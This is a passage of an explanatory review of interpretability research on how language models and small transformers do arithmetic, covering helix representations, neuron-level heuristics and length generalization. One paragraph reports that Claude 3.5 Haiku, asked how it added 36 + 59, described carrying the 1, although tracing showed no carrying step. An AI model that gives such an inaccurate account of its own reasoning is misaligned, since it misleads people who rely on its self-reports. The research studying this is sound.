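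A model could in principle add numbers using only their positions along a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting such a line to GPT-J's values for the numbers from 0 to 99. The line explained 99.7% of the variance, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself is right more than 80% of the time. The line is precise enough to distinguish 25 from 125 but too coarse to give the last digit.

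### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark located four stages in GPT-J, whose 28 layers are numbered from 0 to 27:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position, where the answer will appear.
3. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. The neurons of layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers, with help from a few attention heads.

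Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Of these twenty, eleven carry the helices for a and b, five late heads pass the helix for a + b on to the scores, and four do some of both. Eleven of the 28 neuron layers account for 95% of the layers' combined effect.

The researchers kept the 4,587 neurons that matter most, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their average values. GPT-J still answered 80% of the test questions correctly. They also described each neuron's input as a combination of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, using the four periods of the helix. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance. The formulas also support the division into stages, since the dominant waves are in a and b before layer 19 and in a + b from there on.

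The evidence is weakest for the third stage, the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the angle-addition identities, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The helix for a + b doesn't show how the model computed the sum. GPT-J represents every number from 0 to 99 as a helix, so any method of getting the answer, even a stored table of sums, might produce one.

Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless call this helix compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. A safer claim is that the models represent numbers and answers in the form the Clock requires. The evidence is weaker still for Llama-3.1-8B, because the helix for a + b accounts for less of what happens at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. They note that Nikankin and colleagues, who explain arithmetic in similar models by a bag of heuristics,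 found neurons in a closely related Llama model that behave differently from those in GPT-J.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of Llama-3.1-8B. It uses questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock.

To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. It places the months on a circle of twelve at the position where the question names the month, but it doesn't calculate on that circle, where a half turn would take August straight to February.

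Llama's mistakes suggest that it does not add months on a circle of twelve, where the step from December to January would be no harder than any other. On questions that add at most one full cycle, it gets 82% right for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. When the researchers allowed up to two cycles, it got every question about months right if the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% if the count had to pass December.

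To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions in the model's activations so that copying only the values along those directions from one question to another changes the answer as predicted. Just before the neurons of layer 18 act, the starting month and the number of months to add can still be copied separately. After they act, copying these inputs largely stops working, and the result can be copied instead. The inputs are harder to separate for plain addition, where the success rates before layer 18 are about 62% to 64%, compared with 93% or more for the calendar and clock questions.

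A method that trains directions to have a certain effect could find directions that the model doesn't normally use. Copying between different tasks is a better test, because the method never trained on it. When the researchers copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a months question at layer 18, Llama answered "February". On months questions, these transfers succeeded about as often as Llama answers correctly by itself, and the success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of question.

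When the researchers copied in the other direction, moving the result for "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, Llama tended to output 14 (8 + 6). Across the months questions, it output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. At layer 18, the model therefore hasn't yet converted sums above 12 to the corresponding month numbers.

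A natural explanation for the extra 100 is that 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama never represents the hundreds in these questions because the sums are always small.

Llama often adds correctly even when its final answer is wrong. When it is asked which month comes twenty months after October, for example, the hidden sum is 30 (10 + 20), which corresponds to June. On month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, 63% of the interventions revealed the correct sum. In these cases, the model failed to convert the sum into the right month.

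Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model makes this conversion. The conversion doesn't seem to be a general procedure for modular arithmetic. Llama did poorly when asked directly for (a + b) mod k for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. It did worse on these explicit questions than on the calendar and clock questions, even when the sums were no larger.

### Twenty-eight shared neurons

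Few neurons perform the addition. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output points largely along the directions that carry the answer, and found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. These 28 include all 16 neurons they found for months, all 15 for weekdays, and 25 of the 26 for hours.

Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the search may have missed some neurons with long periods.

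Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and changes the model's values on the circle with the same period. This change can be drawn as an arrow whose length depends on how strongly the neuron fires. On each circle the researchers plotted for "four hours after 18:00", the arrows add up to one that points towards 22. Two of the neurons have period 2 and distinguish odd from even sums. Switching off only these two moved some probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

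Llama's neurons also offer a possible way to multiply. A ReLU neuron can produce products only indirectly, but a neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a smooth cut-off to one of them, and multiplies the two. In the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one factor for the starting point and the other for the number of steps. This would be a convenient way to compute products of sines and cosines, although Feucht and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. The pattern is least clear in plain addition, where all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both factors.

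The researchers also tried to change the model's answers by moving its internal values around the circles. They first trained simple readouts on plain addition to find the directions that represent the sine and cosine of the sum for each period. They then used those directions to set a new sum in the other tasks. For example, "four months after March" has the sum 3 + 4 = 7, and setting it to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

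On average this worked for every task, which is good evidence that the tasks share their circles. But the researchers had to make each circle ten times its usual size, apparently because a normal-sized change to the circles in layer 18 isn't enough to override everything else that affects the answer. Results for individual questions were also noisy, and the method largely failed for "three months after January".

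The account is least consistent for weekdays. Copying between tasks gives sensible results if Monday counts as 5, but steering works best if Saturday counts as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, and they caution that the details may not apply to other models.

### Digits and longer numbers

Other research on language models describes the same kind of arithmetic in terms of digits. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that receive a number like 347 as a single symbol. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites Levy and Geva, who linked separate groups of neurons to each decimal place.

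The two descriptions overlap, since a position on the circle of period 10 is the same as a last digit. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, edited single digits of the answer in Llama-3-8B. To change an answer of 423 to 453, for example, Yan subtracted the direction for a tens digit of 2 and added the direction for a 5. Tens-digit directions learned with one hundreds digit mostly failed with another, but worked after a suitable rotation. The same was true of units-digit directions when the tens digit changed. This would fit a helix, because on the circle of period 100 the step from one number to the next points in a different direction for each tens digit.

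Yan also found that the answer forms at about the same depth as in the work on months. Up to layer 16 of 32, copying the values at the last position from one sum to another had no effect on the answer. From layer 17 on, the model gave the answer to the sum they were copied from every time. Attention was no longer necessary from layer 18 on, so neurons at the last position do the rest of the computation.

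A language model can write the sum of two small numbers as a single symbol, but a longer sum takes several. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it must compute each carry before writing the columns that produce it.

The model's internal values suggest that it estimates the carry on a continuous scale. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential of a column as the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. Rounding the potential down gives the carry. For the tens column of 58 + 67, the units add up to 15, so the potential is 1.5 and the carry is 1. The tens digit of the answer is the last digit of 5 + 6 + 1, which is 2.

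In Qwen's final layer, the internal values change smoothly with the potential instead of jumping from one carry to the next. A potential of 0.99 therefore looks much like one of 1.01, although the first means no carry and the second means a carry of 1. A small internal error near the threshold makes the digit wrong by one, which is the most common mistake Wen and colleagues observed. Their evidence comes mainly from two-dimensional maps of the final layer, which show how the model arranges its results more than how it computes the carry.

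## The same additions described as a bag of heuristics

Before Kantamneni and Tegmark published their work on helices, Nikankin and colleagues examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that none of them does arithmetic with a robust algorithm. On their account, the answers come from thousands of neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as favouring the numbers from 150 to 180 when the right answer lies in that range. Both teams tested their accounts by removing or replacing parts of the models, and the results supported each account.

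### From the whole model to single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues used questions such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and all four operations. Llama3-8B works in stages much like GPT-J's, and its neurons from layer 16 on produce the answer at the last position. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, need to keep their real values for the model to answer correctly, a total of 3,200 for each operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for one operation are unique to it.

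The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers to see when it fires, and used its output weights to work out which numbers' scores it raises. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also the scores of 157 and 159. Other neurons respond to other facts about the question, such as 226 being even. Each neuron adds a small amount to the scores, and the model outputs the number with the highest total.

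Some neurons favour numbers that have little to do with the answer. One neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers ending in 2 or 7, and nine of the ten numbers it favours most end in 2, although the sum could end in any digit. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons indirect heuristics and suggest they supply information to later neurons.

### Five types of rule

The researchers compiled a list of rule types by looking at the activity plots:

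| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | first number is even |
| Pattern | the digits fit a template | result ends in 5 |
| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | 68 − 68 |
| Multi-result (division only) | the result belongs to a small set | 4, 5 or 7 |

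A program then compared each neuron with each rule. If a rule applied to 9,000 questions, for example, the program took the 9,000 questions on which the neuron was most active and counted how many the rule applied to. For rules that promote the answer directly, it also took into account how much the neuron raised the right answer's score. A neuron got a label for each rule where the overlap reached 60%. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation got at least one label.

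Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their list contains only patterns that people recognise. The remaining 9% of neurons also affect the answers, but the researchers could not name any pattern in these neurons' activity plots.

### Removing the rules

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons labeled with a given rule. Accuracy on questions that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, while accuracy on other questions fell less. The model still answered most questions correctly, which the researchers attribute partly to the other rules that apply to each question. Some neurons also fail to fire on questions that fit their rule.

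In another experiment, they worked out which rules apply to a given question and switched off the neurons that fit those rules best. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, both in the finished model and in earlier versions saved during training.

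The account explains the models' mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected the questions that Llama3-8B gets wrong to have fewer matching neurons, but on average they have more. However, the matching neurons raise the right answer's score slightly less on those questions than on the ones the model gets right.

Nikankin and colleagues describe an algorithm as robust, generalizable and "single, cohesive", and give column addition as the example, but they never define the term. They contrast Llama3-8B's mistakes with the robustness of a real algorithm. But Llama3-8B gets 97% of the additions right, and a network that follows an exact procedure with slightly inaccurate values would make mistakes too. The researchers also note that studying models that read one digit at a time, as column addition requires, might lead to different conclusions.

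### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Because single neurons often serve several purposes, the researchers trained a more readable replacement for the neuron layers, made of 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then traced which features contributed to the answer.

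The model computes the sum's approximate size and its last digit along separate paths. On the first path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to another for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to another for sums ending in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues compare the feature for 6 and 9 to an entry in a lookup table, like the one-digit sums that people learn by heart. Simple neurons need this kind of intermediate step to detect sums that end in 5. Suppose a neuron adds one value for each number's last digit and fires if the total is positive. If it fires for 6 + 9 and for 2 + 3, the four values add up to more than zero. The totals for 6 + 3 and 2 + 9 use the same four values, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of those sums, even though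 neither ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They also traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and developed the ability to add separately. The reply describes a correct method that a person would use, but it isn't evidence of how this model adds.

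Finding no carrying step is somewhat weaker evidence than finding the two paths, because the replacement network reproduces the model imperfectly and the researchers simplify the diagrams by hand. They say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The path for size also has to account partly for the carry, since the tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to 8 but the estimate has to be in the nineties.

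The lookup feature for 6 and 9 handles only one pair of digits, but the model uses it in many contexts besides written sums. In one example, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature is active although the text contains no plus sign and no 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

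Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama 3 models. They posed the same calculations as plain arithmetic, word problems and Python code, and found a shared set of neurons that was important in all three formats. The overlap was greatest when they counted only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When a model got a calculation right in one format but wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of these failures for addition and subtraction.

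Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, but the repairs alone don't establish this. The copied values come from layers where the right answer has already begun to form, so copying them might correct a failed run even if that run normally relied on other neurons.

### One sum in both descriptions

The path for the last digit does the same job as the helix's circle of period 10, and the path for size does the job of the line and the circle of period 100. This is how 36 + 59 works in both descriptions:

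| | Rules | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 and 9 give 5, from a table | 216° + 324° = 540°, the position of 5 on the circle of period 10 |
| Size | near 36 plus near 60 gives near 92 | 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95 and 195 on the circle of period 100; the line rules out 195 |
| Permitted error in the size | less than 5 | less than 18°, or 5 numbers |
| Most likely mistake | 85 or 105 | 85 or 105 |

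The permitted error is the same because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. So GPT-J's frequent errors of exactly 10 fit a last-digit rule combined with a rough estimate just as well as they fit the helix.

### When a wave passes for a rule

A single neuron can also fit both descriptions. If a neuron's response to the sum is a smooth wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5, the 10% of questions that activate it most are exactly those with sums ending in 5. It would therefore get the label "result ends in 5" with an overlap of 100%. The test does not measure the neuron's response to the other questions. A neuron that strictly followed the rule would be silent for sums ending in 4 or 6, while the wave is still at 81% of its full height there.

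One example neuron that Nikankin and colleagues print looks like part of a circle. Their program labelled it with digit patterns such as "the tens digit is 6". The ten numbers it favours most, including 63, 163, 164, 363 and 464, all end in 63 or 64. These two endings are neighbouring positions on a circle of period 100.

The circles alone can't explain another neuron in the last layer. The ten numbers that activate it most are 250 to 259. They don't include 150 to 159 or 350 to 359, even though those numbers occupy the same positions on every circle in the helix. Adding the helix's line doesn't explain this in a simple neuron that takes a weighted sum of the line and the circles, because the total for 255 always lies halfway between the totals for 155 and 355 and so can't be higher than both. Llama's neurons multiply two such totals, which could produce a peak in the middle. This neuron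 might therefore still read from a helix, but "responds most to the 250s" is a much simpler description of what it does.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence about neurons has the opposite weakness. Their formula for a neuron's input has 27 adjustable numbers, which define a line and four waves for each of a, b and a + b. That makes about 124,000 numbers across all the neurons they kept in GPT-J. The formulas preserve most of the performance, and 27 is tiny compared with the 10,000 questions for each neuron. But 27 numbers can also give a decent fit to a neuron with a fairly irregular response. The waves also fit the neurons' inputs better than their outputs. The neurons raise and lower the scores of possible answers periodically, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that simple trigonometric functions don't describe these effects well.

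### Predictions that could separate them

The descriptions differ about what should happen when researchers remove the neurons for one last digit. Imagine ten neurons, one for each last digit *j*, that together form a circle. If the sum ends in *s*, neuron *j* adds the following amount to the score of a candidate that ends in *c*:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos 36^\circ(s-j)\big)\,\cos 36^\circ(c-j)$$

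With all ten neurons in place, the right last digit leads its closest rivals by 0.48. Removing the neuron for 5 changes the lead as follows:

| Sum ends in | Lead after removal | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 4 and 6 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 8 |
| 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2 | 0.48 | both neighbours |

On a circle, removing the neuron affects sums ending in 4 and 6 most. The contributions of the other neurons still balance when the sum ends in 5, but when it ends in 6, the removal shifts the total towards 7. If the neuron instead followed a strict rule for sums ending in 5, removing it would affect only those sums. In a real model, the circles of periods 2 and 5 would make up for some of this damage.

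Nikankin and colleagues came close to testing this with their ablations. Removing a rule's neurons hurt performance more on questions that fit the rule than on others, as a bag of heuristics predicts. But the circle also predicts this, because the lead falls by 0.19 for sums ending in 5 and by an average of 0.13 for the other nine digits. The researchers compared each rule's questions with a mixed sample of all other questions, but distinguishing the two explanations would require a digit-by-digit comparison.

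Periods provide another test. The helix has periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, while a rule can use the remainder after division by any number. Nikankin and colleagues dropped divisors of 12, 14, and 16 or more from their list because no neuron matched them, but kept 3, 7, 11 and 13. One of their example neurons for subtraction responds to results that are multiples of 8. The helix's circles can't distinguish 8 from 108, which isn't a multiple of 8, so this neuron needs information from outside the circles.

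The work on calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B supports the description in terms of circles. In that model, 28 shared neurons jointly push the model's values towards the right answer on its circles, and moving those values round the circles changes the answer as predicted. A collection of unrelated rules would give no reason to expect either result.

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. The researchers copied one group's values from one sum into another. For example, copying the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama-3-8B, this produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

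Baeumel and colleagues see this as evidence that the models add through structured processes and "not merely through heuristics". The swaps show an orderly division of labour, but a bag of heuristics with rules for each digit would pass the same test, and so would a helix. The groups are also very large. On average, about 60% of a layer's neurons in Llama-3-8B belong to one of them, so the swaps reveal little about what a single neuron does.

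The answers that missed the target might be more informative. Suppose the original sum is 579 and the new units digit is 3. A model that handles each digit independently would answer 573. A model that combines a last digit with an estimate of the size should tend to answer 583, because it is closer to 579. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units digit in Llama-3-8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. About 49 of those points went to answers made up of digits from the two sums. The other 30 went to other answers, which would include any like 583.

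*Addition in Four Movements* cites another test as evidence for heuristics. Language models failed systematically when researchers permuted the digits or replaced them with unfamiliar symbols. A person who adds in columns could use new symbols after learning what they stand for. But a model that adds on circles would also fail, because training has placed only the familiar numbers on the circles. The failures are therefore evidence against column addition, and they don't show whether the models use heuristics or circles.

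### What each description leaves unexplained

The helix explains why so many neurons share a few periods and how their contributions combine. A list of 3,200 labelled neurons doesn't explain why rules for last digits are common and rules for remainders after division by 12 are absent. The helix also predicts what should happen when researchers change a number's position on a circle.

The heuristic description covers more of what the models do than the helix description. It applies to all four operations and includes neurons for special cases, such as subtracting a number from itself. The helix fits GPT-J's addition and subtraction better than its multiplication and division.

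The heuristic description also allows for irregular errors. On a circle, answers that are 10 too low and 10 too high are equally close to the right one, yet GPT-J gives the lower one much more often. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's scores generally decline as the candidate answers get larger, which favors smaller numbers. This tendency doesn't follow from the rotation, so they had to add it to the explanation separately.

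Some of the disagreement may come from the different prompts the two teams used. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on numbers up to 99, with an instruction to output only a number, and it got 80.5% right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 without any instruction, and it got 23% right. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, because the main direction in which its number representations vary has a sharp break at 100, so a helix fitted to numbers below 100 may not describe larger ones.

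Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but regard them as part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. Neither team fitted rules and waves to the same neurons on the same questions, so it remains unknown how many of the labelled neurons are parts of a circle.

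## Precision and generality come apart

A network can give a wrong answer because it makes errors in carrying out the right rule, or because it follows a wrong rule exactly. It can also answer every question correctly even if all its parts are slightly inaccurate.

### Three things called exact

"Exact" can describe a network's answers, its rule, or a researcher's description of it. Answers are exact if they are right for every input in a stated range. A rule is exact if it determines one output for each input, even a wrong one. A description is exact if it matches the values inside the network. The transformer that adds modulo 113 gives exact answers, and the Clock is an exact rule, but the Clock's formula fits the transformer only approximately, leaving 5% of the variance in the transformer's scores unexplained.

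Approximate parts can produce exact answers because the network outputs only the candidate with the highest score. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 again, with frequency 1 alone, and round every sine and cosine to one decimal place. This puts 5 at (−0.2, −1.0) and 4 at (−0.9, −0.4). The angle-addition identities then place the sum at (−0.22, 0.98), and comparing this point with the rounded position of each candidate gives these scores:

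| Candidate | Exact score | Score with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.92 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.94 |

The scores are slightly off, but 2 still has the highest score. With exact scores, its lead is 0.377. If no score is off by more than e, the correct answer's score can drop by at most e and a rival's can rise by at most e, so the answer stays correct as long as 2e is less than 0.377.

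This condition holds for all 49 sums modulo 7. Rounding moves each point by at most 0.034, and a score multiplies three such points together, so its error is at most 1.034³ − 1, or about 0.11. The lead between two scores can therefore shrink by at most about 0.22, which is well below its size. Rounding to whole numbers fails because it puts both 3 and 4 at (−1, 0), so the method can no longer distinguish 0 + 3 from 0 + 4.

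Extra frequencies make the method more tolerant of error. With all three frequencies, the possible error in each score triples to about 0.33, but the lead grows more than ninefold, to 3.5. The compact proofs for permutation networks rely on the same comparison between error and lead, which also explains why a layer of neurons can use a rough numerical integral. Gromov describes what networks learn as smooth approximations to modular operations, and these can still give perfect accuracy if their errors are small compared with the lead. Perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the parts work precisely.

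### A precise rule with wrong answers

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's method, the standard way to find it, repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million and found that they follow a different rule.

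The rule is easiest to see in base 2, where a number ends in one zero for each time it can be halved evenly. The numbers 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100 in binary, so they end in three and two zeros. The network uses the smaller count, two, and outputs 2² = 4, which is correct. The numbers 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110. The smaller count is zero, so the network outputs 2⁰ = 1, but the correct answer is 7.

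In general, each network has learned a list of divisors and outputs the largest one that divides both numbers. In base 10, the list consists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each multiplied by 1, 5 or 25, because you can tell from a number's last digits whether these divide it. So if two numbers have a greatest common divisor of 15, the network outputs 5. For almost every greatest common divisor Charton tested, the network gave the same answer for at least 99.9% of the pairs with that greatest common divisor.

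Charton scored the networks on random pairs and on how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 they get right:

| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | Divisors correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

The first score is so much higher because most pairs have a small greatest common divisor. The probability that the divisor equals k is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for 1, 15% for 2 and 0.1% for 25. A program that always answered 1 would be right 61% of the time. The probabilities for the 13 divisors in base 10 add up to about 84%, so the rule explains the network's accuracy as well as its individual mistakes.

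How precise such a network is depends on which pairs are counted. It often fails across all pairs, but it is almost perfect on those whose greatest common divisor is on the list. Describing its coverage by this list is reasonable because the prime factors of the base largely determine it, although Charton had to find out by experiment how high the powers of those primes go.

The list also grows with better training data. When the training pairs included more small numbers, the base-10 network got 48 divisors right instead of 13. Also making large divisors more common raised the number to 91 in several larger bases. These networks still followed the same rule of choosing the largest divisor on their list.

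The rule partly broke down when every divisor was equally common in training. In base 10, the network still put pairs into the same classes, but it kept changing its answer for each class. At one point it answered 1 for all pairs with no common factor of 2 or 5. After one more round of training it answered 11 or 19 for these pairs, and after another round it answered 73. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%, while the number of divisors it got right hardly changed.

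In base 1000, a network trained this way eventually gave 18 different answers within a single class. It later learned 95 of the first 100 divisors, but was right on only 43% of pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. The network became more general, in that it learned more divisors, but its answers became harder to predict.

Charton worked out the rules from inputs and outputs alone. They describe the behaviour of most of the networks almost perfectly, but don't show which weights test for divisibility or how. Different internal mechanisms could produce the same answers, so Charton's claim that such experiments reveal the algorithm inside a network is too strong.

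### Right for some classes of numbers

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used the same approach on a harder calculation from the Collatz sequence, a well-known puzzle in number theory. The calculation starts with an odd number n and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. It then halves the result until it is odd again. Starting from 13, for example, one rise gives 20, and two halvings give 10 and then 5. With r rises and h halvings, the answer is

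$$\frac{\left(\tfrac32\right)^r(n+1)-1}{2^h}.$$

The formula is simple once r and h are known, and the last binary digits of n give both.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on numbers up to a trillion. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. But each network was right over 95% of the time for numbers with certain binary endings and less than 1% of the time for the rest.

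Each of these endings corresponds to one combination of r and h, which covers 1/2^(r+h) of all odd numbers. The base-11 network learned the cases with one or two rises and a single halving. These cases cover 1/4 + 1/8 = 37.5% of odd numbers, and the network's accuracy was 37%.

The wrong answers mostly follow the same logic. If a number needs more than one halving after one or two rises, the base-11 network still halves only once. For 13, this gives 10, twice the right answer. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers are the right answer multiplied by a power of two. If a number needs more rises than a network has learned, the network usually applies the largest number of rises it has learned, then halves once.

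Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks don't learn an algorithm that is valid for all inputs. But one short procedure accounts for most of both their right and wrong answers. It uses r and h up to the largest values learned, then applies the formula. So it is reasonable to say that each network follows an algorithm that solves the problem only for some numbers.

The researchers can predict what networks in odd bases will answer, but they don't know how these networks recognise binary endings. In base 11, the last digit doesn't even show whether a number is odd. Nearly all networks trained only to convert numbers between bases failed unless one base was a multiple of the other. Networks in odd bases that had to output only r and h never exceeded 25% accuracy.

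### Solutions that work at one length

A mechanism can also be exact for inputs of one length and fail on longer ones. Suppose that in a list of ones and zeros, each one means "flip the light switch" and each zero means "leave it alone", and the task is to work out whether the light ends up on. A person can do this for a list of any length by keeping track of the switch and applying the same rule to each symbol. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of symbols in the list.

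*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers can simulate automata. An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, such as on and off, that changes state as it reads symbols. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if it has far fewer layers than the number of steps it replaces.

It has been proved that shortcuts always exist. To combine eight permutations, for example, a network can combine neighbouring pairs to get four results, then two, then one. This takes three rounds, whereas combining them one at a time takes seven steps. A hundred permutations need only seven rounds. The method works because the grouping doesn't affect the result. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes language models that combine permutations in a similar way, and a variant in which the model first computes whether the resulting permutation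 is even or odd.

Some automata allow even shallower solutions. For the light switch, a single layer can count the ones and check whether the total is even. Such constructions are exact, but only up to a given length. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each length, so by this definition a network need not work on longer lists.

They then trained transformers on lists of 100 symbols for 19 automata. For each automaton, including one that combines permutations of five items, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate. They also tested some of the tasks on longer lists, where the transformers' accuracy fell sharply while an LSTM's stayed at 100%. The transformers' accuracy on the light-switch task also fell when ones were more or less common than in training.

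Counting would explain these failures. A random list of 100 ones and zeros has only about a one in a thousand chance of containing more than 65 ones, but nearly every list of 200 contains more than that. A network that has to learn separately whether each count is even gets almost no training examples of the counts it needs for longer lists. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found more errors at counts that were rare in training. However, they did not fully work out the trained networks' mechanisms, and they don't claim that these mechanisms match the constructions in the proofs.

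Later tests have complicated the contrast between transformers and recurrent networks. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) tested both on modular addition of up to 30 numbers and on permutations. Even when the training data covered every length in the test, transformers seemed to learn a separate solution for each length. Training them on one length helped little with the others and sometimes made performance worse, whereas training recurrent networks on one length improved their performance on others.

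But recurrent networks also failed on longer lists when they had to write out all the partial sums after reading the whole input, probably because they had to remember too much. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), recurrence extended the range of lengths networks could handle, but performance still approached chance on much longer lists.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found that even networks with the same design and training data can differ in whether they can sort lists longer than those they trained on. They trained transformers with two attention layers to sort 16 numbers, changing only the random starting weights. All the networks sorted random lists of 16 perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly and others almost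 never succeeded. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

The difference seems to come from numbers that are close together. To find the next number, a network that relies on one attention layer spreads its attention over several candidates, and later parts appear to pick the right one. This works if the candidates are far enough apart. Numbers in longer lists drawn from the same range are closer together, and the networks that rely on one layer fail even on short lists if the numbers are consecutive. Random tests so rarely include such lists that these networks appeared perfect. Failures of this kind can't go unnoticed in addition modulo 113, because researchers have checked all 12,769 sums.

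Using both layers isn't always an advantage. When the task was to find the smallest number, the networks that relied on one layer did better on longer lists.

### How general is the addition network?

A network can generalize to unseen questions from the same table, to larger inputs or other moduli, or to other tasks. The network that adds modulo 113 generalizes fully in the first sense. It was trained on 30% of the pairs in its table and answers every pair correctly.

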